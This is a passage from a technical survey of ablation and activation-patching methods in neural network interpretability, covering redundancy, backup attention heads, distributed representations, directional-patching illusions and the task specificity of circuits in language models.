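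The definition also has a problem that matters for networks with counterweights. In an example Halpern takes from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, Bodyguard puts an antidote in Victim's coffee, and Assassin adds poison only because Bodyguard has done so. Victim survives. If we hold Assassin's action fixed and remove the antidote, Victim dies, so Bodyguard counts as a cause of the survival. Halpern concedes that this seems unreasonable, since Bodyguard only neutralised a threat he had provoked.

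A head whose signal triggers an equal and opposite response is in the same position as Bodyguard. Passing Halpern's test therefore shows that a component was active on a route to the answer, but not that the network benefited from it.

### Joint ablation and interaction terms

Let Δ(A) be the fall in the score when a researcher ablates A, and Δ(A, B) the fall when A and B go together. The interaction between them is

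I(A, B) = Δ(A, B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B).

The interaction is also the amount by which A's effect grows once B is gone, because Δ(A, B) − Δ(B) is A's effect in a network without B. In the OR network, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1. If the output needed both units, ablating either one or both would reduce it by 1, so the interaction would be 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. For units that contribute independently, it is 0. Larger sets have a further interaction term for every subset of three or more components, and the joint effect is the sum of all the single effects and interactions.

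*Conditional Co-Ablation* reports these quantities for IOI in GPT-2 small. The intact model's margin on the paper's prompts was 2.57, and each effect is the drop in that margin under zero ablation.

| Ablated heads | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primary name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the three name movers, the heads that do most of the copying, reduces the margin by only about a tenth. Removing them together with the eight backups reduces it by 1.9 times the sum of the eleven heads' individual effects, whereas the effects of a random set of the same size roughly add up. The interaction between the two groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. Removing the backups reduces the margin by 0.30 while the name movers are present and by 1.02 once they are gone.

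When a researcher ablates only the three name movers, their effects appear almost perfectly additive. The redundancy shows up only when the researcher ablates their substitutes at the same time.

Direct contributions show how far the but-for test underestimates these heads. The three name movers directly supply 2.52 of the 2.57 logits, so removing them while holding everything else fixed would leave a margin of about 0.05 instead of 2.29. In the actual ablation, the direct contribution of the eight backups rises from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads rises from −0.77 to 0.39. The study attributes the small loss to the eight backups, but by these figures the other 133 heads account for slightly more than half of the change across the remaining heads. Part of their change came from heads that had been counteracting the name movers and did so less after the ablation, so 2.52 somewhat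 overstates the name movers' net value to the network.

The eight backups also differ from one another. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured how each one's ablation effect changes when the name movers are also ablated. They replaced head outputs with those from a matching sentence that has three different names. The effect of head 10.2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31, as expected of a backup. Head 11.2 went from harming the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. But the effects of heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 changed by at most 0.02. These three behave much like name movers, and on this measure they are additional contributors, although they are labelled as backups.

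### Searching for backups after removing the primary heads

*Conditional Co-Ablation* turns the interaction into a search method, CoAx. The researcher supplies a primary set S, here the three name movers, and ablates every other head u twice, once in the intact network and once with S already removed. The score is

growth(u) = E(effect of u with S removed) − E(effect of u with S present).

E measures how much an ablation disturbs the network's predictions. It is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact network. E is zero if every logit shifts by the same amount, since that leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers can compute E without knowing which answer is right.

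The AUC measures how often a documented backup ranks above a head that isn't one. It is 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. CoAx reached 0.941. Ranking the heads by single ablation gave 0.603, and the best of the standard scores computed on the intact network, a gradient-based approximation, gave 0.665. Measuring effects only after removing the name movers gave 0.758, so most of the improvement comes from subtracting the importance each head had before the removal. Despite the high AUC, only four of the eight backups are among the first eight heads in CoAx's ranking.

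The backup heads respond to the loss of the name movers in particular, rather than to any sufficiently disruptive ablation. To test this, the study searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that best matched the name movers in the damage their removal did, how far it shifted the predictions, and their average depth. Removing the 16 best-matching sets gave an average AUC of about 0.40.

The labels give CoAx some advantage, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by knocking out the name movers. The study therefore built a second reference set without removing anything. It consists of five heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little in the intact network. Three of the five are documented backups. CoAx scored 0.983 at recovering this set, and single ablation scored 0.444.

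### Why standard scores can miss a dormant backup

The study also proves that some backups are impossible to recognise from standard measurements on the intact network. Let q be 1 while the primary set is present and 0 after its removal. Take a backup b and an irrelevant unit n, both with activation 1, and let the strength of the answer's signal be

q + (1 − q) × b.

The irrelevant unit, n, does not appear in the formula, so ablating it changes nothing. While q = 1, the signal is 1 whatever the value of b, so ablating b changes nothing either. A tiny change in either unit also has no effect, so both have a derivative of zero. Since b and n also have the same activation, any score computed only from activation, derivative and ablation effect must rank them equally.

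Ablating the primary set makes q = 0, so the signal equals b. The signal stays at 1 because the backup fully compensates. Then ablating b as well reduces the signal to 0, while ablating n still changes nothing.

The proof requires a perfectly dormant backup, and it covers only scores computed from those three quantities. But in the intact network, the documented backups already attend to the correct name 5.8 times as strongly as other heads do. Ranking heads by that attention recovers the backups at 0.96, slightly better than CoAx. Ranking heads by how closely their activity follows the name movers' activity gives 0.93. An intact network can therefore contain plenty of evidence about its backups, but researchers need to know what to look for. For example, they can use the attention pattern only if they already understand what a name mover does.

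Outside this circuit, the evidence for CoAx is much weaker. Across twelve tests and four kinds of primary head in GPT-2 small, its scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with how much repair each head carried out. In eight other models, the study removed a primary set of induction heads along with the heads CoAx selected. This did more damage than removing random heads in every model, 6.7 times as much on average across model families. But the gradient-based score that had performed poorly on IOI reached 6.9 times without any conditioning.

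### Restoring components as well as removing them

Mueller recommends that researchers ablate a component's activation where it is present and also inject it where it is absent. In the overdetermined network, restoring either unit after ablating both raises the output from 0 to 1, so this test finds both causes without a search over combinations.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared removing a head with restoring it on IOI. To remove a head, they ran the original sentence with the head's output from a second sentence that had different names. To restore it, they ran the second sentence with the head's output from the original. For name mover 9.9, removal caused a loss of 0.29 logits and restoration a gain of 2.58. Across all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, the rankings by removal and by restoration had a correlation of only 0.51. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation was 0.15. When the second sentence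 only swapped the two names, the correlation in GPT-2 small rose to 0.92. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how different the two prompts are.

Restoration can also rank important components too low. Nine heads that help detect the repeated name or pass on information about it rank between 2nd and 26th by removal, but between 19th and 139th by restoration. Their output is of little use unless other heads are also working on the original sentence. Restoration therefore tends to find components that can act alone, while removal tends to find components that have no substitute.

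Removal and restoration can both miss a dormant backup. Restoring it means inserting its output from the intact run, which is close to nothing. Restoring head 10.2 gains only about 0.12, and removing it loses 0.05, although its effect is 0.31 once the name movers are gone. To find such a head, a researcher has to remove the components it backs up.

### Costs and limits of joint ablation

Testing every combination is out of the question. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. CoAx avoids this by removing the whole primary set at once. For a candidate u and primary heads s and t, the change in u's effect is

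I(u, s) + I(u, t) + I(u, s, t),

and with more primary heads it includes every interaction between u and any of them. CoAx measures the total without calculating the terms, so 141 candidates need only 283 evaluations. It cannot tell which term is responsible, and terms of opposite sign may cancel.

The researcher has to choose the primary set, and the result depends on that choice. Removing only one of the three name movers was enough for an AUC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the set lowered the AUC to 0.74. Direct effects provide a starting point for finding name movers, but there may be none for redundant heads earlier in the computation. Mueller makes a similar point about overdetermination, where it is unclear which sets of components to search.

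Larger joint ablations are also harder to interpret. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the margin by 4.75 logits, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help when it is intact, since ablating only them lowers the margin by 1.44. Without the circuit, they push the network towards the wrong name, so ablating them as well raises the margin by about 1.1. Ablating more of the network is therefore not always a stricter test of whether it can do without a component.

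A large drop in accuracy also doesn't prove that the second group of heads was a backup. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, accuracy was 71% after removing the name movers and the eight documented backups, but 18% after removing the name movers and the eight heads that the gradient-based score ranked highest, none of which is a documented backup. Those heads may do other work that the task requires, or the ablation may have caused damage beyond the task. To help separate redundancy from general damage, researchers can compare joint ablations with ablations of matched random sets and check whether removing the second group has a larger effect once the first is gone.

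## Abilities spread across many units

A network can keep its score after losing a component that has no substitute, if that component supplies only a small share of what the ability needs. In such a *distributed representation*, no part could do the whole job alone, as a redundant part could. Ablating half of the parts and measuring the output in logits distinguishes distribution from redundancy. The parts' total contribution falls by half if they supply equal shares, but the output stays the same if any one part is enough.

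Researchers often describe what a network represents as *features*, properties of the input such as "this word is a name". Many researchers think language models represent features as directions in activation space. One direction can involve many neurons, and one neuron can take part in many directions. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called *polysemantic*, and ablating it slightly weakens each of them. A likely cause of polysemanticity is *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) mentions a toy network whose layers hold 64 circuits but are only 21 neurons wide, with only one circuit active at a time.

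### A feature shared by 100 neurons

Suppose 100 neurons hold equal shares of a feature of strength s, so that each outputs s/10. A later component reads them along the direction v, a vector whose 100 entries are all 1/10. It receives

v · a = 100 × (1/10) × (s/10) = s,

where a is the vector of the neurons' outputs. Setting one neuron to zero leaves 99 of the 100 terms, so the component receives 0.99s and the feature loses 1% of its strength. Projecting out the direction means replacing a with a − (v · a)v. This subtracts s/10 from every neuron, and the component receives nothing. Any other pattern that the same neurons carry at right angles to v survives.

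If a feature is spread evenly across 100 neurons and adds 2 logits to the margin between two answers, ablating one neuron lowers the margin by only 0.02 logits. A researcher who tests the neurons one at a time and keeps only those with an effect above 0.05 logits will discard all 100 and wrongly conclude that the network does not use the feature.

If the effects are measured in logits, the mistake can still be noticed by adding up the 100 small effects, which come to 2. This doesn't work with KL divergence, which for small changes grows with the square of the change in the logits. If the feature supplies the whole margin, ablating one neuron produces a divergence of about 0.00002 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The 100 divergences add up to 0.002, whereas removing the direction produces one of 0.33, about 150 times as much. For the name movers and their backups, a joint effect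 larger than the sum of the single effects was evidence of redundancy because the score was a logit margin. With KL, the same pattern appears even when the neurons' contributions simply add up, without any compensation.

### Single units and generalisation

Researchers disputed the importance of single units before most of the work on language models. Morcos and colleagues ablated growing random sets of units in image networks and recorded how quickly accuracy fell. It fell faster in networks trained on partly random labels, which they could only memorise, than in networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks with the same architecture and the true CIFAR-10 labels, the five that generalised best were more robust to ablation than the five that generalised worst. Across 192 networks with varied training settings, robustness to ablation and test accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.914.

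Their explanation is that a network that memorises needs more of its capacity, so random damage is more likely to hit something it uses. Memorising networks were also more sensitive to noise added to all the units at once, in random directions.

Morcos and colleagues also found that a unit's selectivity, or how much more strongly it responds to one class of image than to the others, is a poor predictor of its importance. The correlation between selectivity and the damage done by ablation was 0.095 in a network for handwritten digits and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 networks. They warned that trying to understand a network by studying its most selective units may be misleading.

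Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that the result depends on how performance is measured. They removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. With the same number of test images in each class, a 23-point fall in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Among 365 classes, some will show falls by chance, but chance would not explain why the classes that fell most were places with beds. Ablating the ten most important units for a class cut its accuracy by more than 40 points on average, while ablating random units had almost no effect.

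A unit can be nearly irrelevant to overall accuracy but important for a few classes. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) criticizes the method both sides used, ablating single units, because it can mislead when units are redundant and can't show whether a network needs to learn selective units in the first place. To test that, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on selectivity, as *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) recounts. In a follow-up, they found that reducing selectivity made networks more robust to naturalistic corruptions of the input.

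Recent work on language models also counts against the idea that units do not matter. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ablating the 0.1% of neurons most closely associated with a task in six models. Removing the neurons for language tasks introduced grammatical errors but largely preserved reasoning, and removing those for physical reasoning did the reverse. These results are compatible with abilities being spread across many units, since 0.1% of 300,000 neurons is 300 neurons.

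### Removing a unit and removing a direction

Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, compared the two kinds of ablation on the same features. He trained a 12-layer transformer with 125 million parameters, in which logical units take up a quarter of each MLP block. Each logical unit computes two values between 0 and 1, A and B, and outputs A × B ("A and B") and A × (1 − B) ("A and not B"). One unit in the first layer separates function words from content words. Its A is high for very common tokens such as commas and "the", and its B helps tell those from words like "Nintendo".

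Ablating this unit's output, or flipping its B, changed the network's predictions by less than 0.001 nats. Oskin then projected the function/content direction out of the whole layer's output. This harmed the predictions 148 times as much as projecting out a random direction of equal norm, and the damage was concentrated on function words. For a second unit, which marks sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228.

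The projection cannot establish Oskin's claim that the units are redundant, because it removes the direction from the layer's output whether later layers depend on every unit's contribution or would work with only a few. Oskin also points out that ablating all the logical blocks in the network increases the loss by 5.16 nats, while the increases from ablating them one layer at a time add up to only about 3.5. This doesn't establish redundancy either, because the combined increase can exceed the sum of the separate ones without any redundancy, as with the 100 neurons. Ablating progressively larger sets of units would be more informative, because it would show whether the logits fall steadily or stay stable until few units are left.

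The experiment also covers only two directions in the first layer of one purpose-built model, which has fewer than ten clearly logical units in total. The ratio doesn't show how large the loss was, since 148 times a tiny loss may still be small. Oskin concludes that in a redundant network, researchers must ablate directions rather than units to avoid systematically understating importance. This warning is sensible, but single units can matter a great deal in ordinary models. In the true-or-false task described earlier, one or two neurons accounted for over half of the margin.

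### Directions that the network does not use

Researchers can test each of a network's neurons, but they can't test every direction because there are infinitely many. A search for a direction with a large effect may therefore return one that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen.

A component's activation might have two coordinates, one that no later component uses and one that can change the answer. If prompt P produces the activation (1, 0) and prompt Q produces (−1, 0), replacing Q's whole activation with P's doesn't affect the answer, because only the unused coordinate changes.

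If we now patch only along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2, P's projection on v is 1/√2 and Q's is −1/√2, so the patch adds √2 × v = (1, 1) to Q's activation. The result is (0, 1), which activates the second coordinate and changes the answer as if the network had been using this component to distinguish the prompts. Ablation can cause the same problem. Projecting out the diagonal turns (1, 0) into (½, −½) and (−1, 0) into (−½, ½), which activates the second coordinate, so the argument's first premise fails.

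On the indirect-object task, Makelov and colleagues found a direction of this kind in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the circuit. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer as intended. They find it implausible, as a general alternative explanation, that the patch separates two signals in the layer that normally cancel, because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would then have to contain such a pair.

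Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing the effect of patching a learned direction with that of patching the entire state at the same place, which requires no training. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching all of it. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the example, one diagonal moves the second coordinate by +1, the other moves it by −1, and the whole patch leaves it unchanged. When Qwen2.5-0.5B judged film reviews, patching a DAS direction in the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole state. Across fourteen models, most of this excess disappeared when the direction was trained to match the effect of the whole state instead of to produce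 ever larger effects.

A more common control is a random direction. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, ablated a direction in a Llama model that predicted which way the model would respond to a prompt. This cut the rate of one response by more than half, while ablating a random direction of equal norm changed nothing. A second direction, found using a complementary set of items, reproduced the effect and had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with the first. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a similarity close to 0, so the first direction was not just an accident of the items used to find it. But the same search could find the same unused pathway both times.

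Random directions are also a weak control, because there may be little activity along them to remove. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) reports that a direction fitted to scores for texts accounted for between 1.63% and 4.82% of the variance in five sets of activations, while the average for random directions was never above 0.26%. Matching the lengths of the two vectors doesn't help, because length doesn't affect the result of a projection. A fairer control is a direction with about as much activity along it as the fitted one, or a direction fitted in the same way to shuffled labels. In that study, after a direction fitted to shuffled labels was removed, a separate model could still predict the scores from the activations about as well as before.

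Neither control rules out an unused pathway. To test for one, researchers can discard the part of the direction that later weights ignore and check whether activations along the rest still differ between prompts. In the two-coordinate example, the rest is the second coordinate, which is 0 for both prompts. Makelov and colleagues call for evidence about the mechanism beyond the effect on the output, and argue that directions in the residual stream are less prone to the illusion. Oskin's sentence-boundary direction is less prone to the illusion than a DAS direction in the middle of an MLP block, because he used the unit's own direction and removed it from the layer's output.

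### Ablating unimportant parts in every combination

Bushnaq and colleagues try to find the parts of a network without assuming that they are neurons or heads. They split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 simple pieces, which add up to the original matrices apart from a small remainder. About 10,000 of the pieces ended up in use, and the model needed about 205 of them on average at each position in a text. Pieces in the attention layers typically span several heads, so ablating one head would remove only part of such a piece.

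A second network, trained together with the pieces, gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at each position. Bushnaq and colleagues multiply each piece by any factor from g to 1, so a piece with importance 1 stays as it is, while one with importance 0 may be shrunk or removed. The output should stay the same for every combination of these factors.

This is much stricter than requiring the output to survive the removal of all unimportant pieces together, which tests only one combination. Suppose that two pieces each supply the same 2 logits and either is enough, or that one piece adds 2 logits and another subtracts 2:

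| Ablation | Either piece is enough | The pieces cancel |
|---|---|---|
| First piece | no change | margin falls by 2 |
| Second piece | no change | margin rises by 2 |
| Both | margin falls by 2 | no change |

Ablating pieces one at a time misses a redundant pair, because either piece can do the job without the other. If two pieces cancel each other's effects, ablating everything together misses them. When the second piece counteracts the first and stops when the first does, ablating the first alone also has no effect, and only ablating the second alone reveals the pair. Testing every combination catches all of these cases, but it doesn't settle which of two redundant pieces produces the behavior, because marking either one as important is enough to pass the test.

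A decomposition that explains nothing would also pass the weaker test. For each training input, one could invent a separate piece that reproduces the model's output on that input, label it unimportant for every other input, and then add one last piece to make the sum equal the original weights. Removing all the unimportant pieces would then give a perfect result on each input, although the pieces amount to a lookup table. This decomposition fails the stricter test because pieces invented for other inputs interfere when they stay in place.

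No one can try every combination of supposedly unimportant pieces, so Bushnaq and colleagues sampled some at random and searched for others that do as much damage as possible. Under random combinations, the model's average loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original had reached after about 27% of its training compute. The adversarial search did far more damage. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Some combinations therefore change the output drastically, and the decomposition does not meet its own standard.

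Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that complete robustness to ablation is desirable, because an adversary can exploit accidental interference. Suppose 10,000 unimportant pieces each shift the margin by 0.001 logits, half towards the answer and half away from it. Removing them all leaves the margin unchanged, and removing a random half typically changes it by about 0.05 logits. An adversary who removes only the 5,000 helpful pieces lowers it by 5 logits. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness only to ablations that someone might realistically perform. This requirement is reasonable for editing a model, but it weakens the claim that the unimportant pieces play no part in the computation.

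The size of the damage alone isn't enough to tell whether an adversary has combined 5,000 accidental effects or found a feature that 5,000 pieces share. A shared feature should have the same influence on other inputs that contain it, whereas accidental effects on one sentence should not carry over to the next. The adversarial search kept each piece's setting the same across a batch of 128 sequences, so accidental effects on a single sentence are unlikely to explain all of the damage. Applying the combinations it found to new text would be a stronger test.

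## Whether the damage is specific to the ability

A large fall in a score can come from damage to a part that every task needs. A computer displays nothing without a power supply, but the power supply has no special role in graphics. Similarly, a language model could contain an MLP block that all its later layers depend on. Ablating that block might remove the whole margin between "Mary" and "John", giving it a necessity score of 1 for indirect object identification. It would also score 1 for arithmetic and translation. The block would be causally involved in all three tasks, but we couldn't learn from its score how the network picks out the recipient.

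Researchers also need to know an ablation's specificity, which is how much more it harms one ability than others. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a parable about methods in brain research, describes a neuropsychologist who tests a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She selects the few with a problem specific to video output and finds that their damage overlaps on the video card. People who study neural networks have an advantage over her because they can choose which part to damage and then try other damage on the same network.

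### Controls for general damage

The simplest control is to ablate the same number of randomly chosen components. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) does this for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. It compares ablating the 2% of heads in each layer that behave most like induction heads with ablating the same number of random heads in each layer. Matching the layers matters because damage to early layers reaches more of the network than damage near the output.

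Ablating a random set of heads of the same size shows whether losing any set that large would have had the same effect, but not whether the chosen heads are used for one task or for all of them. Most heads matter little on most inputs, so ablating a set that every task depends on will do more damage than ablating a random set, whichever task is tested.

A stricter control matches the amount of damage. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) examines which parts of language models help to predict human brain activity. Ablating the core parameters that several languages share made predictions of brain activity worse, but it also made the models extremely bad at predicting text. The paper acknowledges that its random control doesn't fully rule out general corruption. It proposes varying the size of the ablation, and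 comparing ablations that damage language modelling equally but remove different parameters. If only one of two equally damaging ablations harms the ability, general damage is a poor explanation for the harm.

Researchers can also test the damaged network on other tasks. Suppose an ablation lowers accuracy on arithmetic by 60 points and on copying by 2. The damage may be specific to arithmetic, or arithmetic may be more fragile, so that any damage this severe would affect it first.

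A *double dissociation* excludes that explanation. It requires two ablations, where one harms task 1 and spares task 2, and the other does the reverse. The classic pattern comes from aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. As *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) summarises it, people with Broca's aphasia typically speak with effort and little grammar but understand relatively well, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but with disrupted meaning.

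The second ablation helps rule out the possibility that both tasks depend on a single resource. Suppose they do, and that neither score can rise when the resource shrinks. If A leaves a lower score than B on task 1, A must have left less of the resource, so its score on task 2 can't be higher than B's. In a double dissociation it is higher, so at least two things must differ between the ablations. The argument compares scores only within each task, so a point of accuracy doesn't have to mean the same thing on both.

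### Two routes for copying text

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports a double dissociation between two groups of attention heads. Token heads copy the next token of an earlier passage, while concept heads copy whole words or names that span several tokens.

To find these heads, Feucht and colleagues took each head's output from a prompt that repeats an earlier passage and inserted it into a prompt without the repetition. If this made the next token of a random sequence more likely, the head got a high token score. If it made the second token of a name more likely before the model had read the first, the head got a high concept score, since it was probably carrying the whole name.

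They then ablated the highest-scoring heads, using each head's mean output over random documents. The models received a list of ten words and had to complete a second list of translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. Llama-2-7b gave these results:

| Ablated heads | Translations, synonyms, antonyms | Copying nonsense tokens | Copying English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept heads | accuracy falls | no effect | no effect |
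| Token heads | still works | fails | no effect |

Copying English words survives both ablations because the model can do it by either route.

With 32 token heads ablated, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence that it was supposed to copy, and Llama-3-8b rewrote a piece of Python code in a different style. Both errors changed the wording but kept the meaning, whereas we would expect general damage to disturb the meaning too. But Feucht and colleagues chose 32 because ablating too many heads stopped the models from copying at all, so the specific deficit appears only when the number of ablated heads is within a certain range.

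The heads were selected with one test and the deficits appeared in others, which makes the result stronger than if the heads had been chosen because ablating them harms translation. However, ablating token heads had a less distinct effect in Pythia-6.9b, and the separation was weaker for single-token words.

### How specific are circuits?

The heads in that experiment were chosen based on a hypothesis about copying. Many researchers instead use an algorithm to find the circuit for a task, then ablate it to confirm that it is necessary. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether such circuits are specific to their tasks.

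The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and the Easy and Challenge sets of ARC, a collection of school science questions. The five models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, the instruction-tuned versions of both, and Qwen3 4B.

For each task, Li and Subramani paired each of 1,000 inputs with a corrupted version that has a different answer. They estimated every component's importance by multiplying the difference between its activations on the two inputs by a measure of how sensitive the answer is to that activation. They used two methods to measure this sensitivity. EAP-IG averages it over five steps between the inputs, and RelP computes it with modified rules for passing gradients back through the network. Both methods are faster than ablating components one by one.

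For each input, they selected the top 10% of components. The task's circuit consists of the components that appear in at least half of the 1,000 selections. *Reuse* is the average share of an input's selection that belongs to this circuit, so it is high if the same components matter across inputs. They did this twice, once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks (the "component-level" circuits) and once with single MLP neurons.

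Finally, they set each circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new inputs. Their two main measures are:

necessity = (accuracy with a control set ablated − accuracy with the circuit ablated) ÷ accuracy of the intact network

specificity gap = fall on a task from ablating its own circuit − average fall on that task from ablating each of the other five circuits

The control is a random set of components from outside the circuit, matched to it in size and mix of component types. This definition of necessity is stricter than the earlier one from Barez and colleagues, which subtracts nothing for random damage. Suppose a model solves 98% of additions, 65% with the control ablated and 10% with the addition circuit ablated. Necessity is (65 − 10) ÷ 98, or 0.56, instead of 0.90 under the earlier definition. Ablating the addition circuit lowers addition by 88 points. If ablating the other tasks'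 circuits lowers it by 87 points on average, the specificity gap is 1 point. Ablating the addition circuit then harms addition far more than ablating a random set does, but barely more than ablating the circuits for other tasks, such as answering science questions.

The example is invented, but the component-level results with EAP-IG look much like it:

| | Component-level, EAP-IG | Component-level, RelP | Neuron-level, EAP-IG | Neuron-level, RelP |
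|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Gap with mean ablation | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

The component-level circuits are stable across inputs, but ablating a task's own circuit does little more damage than ablating another task's circuit. The average gap of 5.4 points for RelP comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where the gap is about 13 points. In the other three models, it is between −1.0 and 1.1. The last row shows that the low gaps do not depend on using zero as the replacement value.

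Much of this comes from the MLP blocks. They make up about 4% of the components in Llama-3.2-3B, but its EAP-IG circuit for addition contains all 28 of them. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and each input's selection is limited to 24 components, so when the MLP blocks rank highest, the circuits for different tasks can hardly differ. In the Gemma models, the circuits for Boolean logic and IOI were identical.

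This also undermines the random control. Every component-level circuit from EAP-IG contains more than half of its model's MLP blocks, so too few are left outside the circuit to build a control with the same mix of MLP blocks and attention heads. The controls must have contained fewer MLP blocks, and the necessity of 0.56 may partly reflect that a whole MLP block matters more than a head. The specificity gap doesn't use the control, so it avoids this problem.

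The choice of method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The component-level circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Similarity between two tasks' circuits may therefore mostly reflect the algorithm that found them.

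Each pair of component-level circuits also has parts that belong to only one of the two tasks, and the mechanism specific to that task might lie there. Li and Subramani tested this using only components that appeared for every input. For five of the six tasks, ablating the shared parts did the most damage, and ablating the exclusive parts harmed other tasks about as much as the task they belonged to. The exception was addition, where ablating the exclusive parts removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on other tasks.

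### What neuron-level circuits gain and lose

Ablating single neurons gives much larger specificity gaps than ablating a whole MLP block, plausibly because a block contains the neurons of many tasks and, through superposition, even more features. But the damage is still only partly specific. In Gemma 2 2B, the three multiple-choice tasks lost 55% to 72% of their accuracy when their own neuron-level circuits were ablated, and 26% to 31% when another task's circuit was ablated.

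The gap also depends on which tasks are used for comparison. For ARC Easy, one of the five "other" tasks is ARC Challenge, and the neuron-level circuits of these two overlap far more than those of any other pair. Damage specific to science questions therefore makes the gap smaller for both tasks. The Boolean logic results can show only a limited amount, because the model is already close to guessing on that task and has little accuracy to lose.

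The low reuse is a more serious weakness. On a typical input, about 96% of the neurons that the method ranks as important are not in the task's circuit. For IOI, ablating the neuron-level circuit left accuracy unchanged.

A related test by Li and Subramani on Gemma 2 2B suggests why. They ablated features, which here are directions that a separate network called a sparse autoencoder had learned from the model's activations. Ablating the 256 features that recur across IOI sentences left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each sentence's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats, making that name at least 160,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary by sentence. A fixed list of units can therefore miss most of what produces the answer, even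 when every sentence has the same structure.

All of this evidence comes from models with at most 4 billion parameters and tasks with short answers. Li and Subramani note that larger models might have the capacity for circuits that are both stable and specific.

### Separating heads that overlap

Even a comparison between two sets of components can mislead if the sets overlap, or if some components in one set partly perform the other set's function. Research on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, is a good example.

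*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) attributed this ability mainly to induction heads. Later researchers found a second candidate, function-vector (FV) heads, whose outputs encode the task that the examples demonstrate. Adding these outputs to a run without useful examples can make the model perform the task.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function vector (FV) heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head an induction score for how strongly it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. They also gave it an FV score for how much its average output on a task helps the model do that task when the answers in the examples are shuffled. The top 2% of heads by each score had no overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15%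 in the other five. But a typical FV head still had a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked similarly high by FV score.

Yin and Steinhardt then mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten worked examples in each prompt. At first, ablating induction heads did more damage than ablating random heads, as earlier studies had found. As the sets grew, the damage also approached that from ablating FV heads, but the induction and FV sets had more heads in common, so the two ablations became more alike.

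Some heads are both induction heads and function vector (FV) heads, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test, sparing the top 2% of FV heads when they ablated induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads now did about as much damage as ablating random heads, while ablating FV heads still reduced accuracy substantially. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that most of the earlier effect of ablating induction heads came from heads with both properties, and that FV heads are the main drivers of in-context learning.

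The exclusion improves the comparison considerably, but heads in the top 2% for both scores are not ablated in either test, so the results do not show which of their two properties matters. Accuracy could also have stayed the same because the spared FV heads compensated, doing work that induction heads normally share. The result also depends on model size, because the two kinds of head had similar effects in the smallest model.

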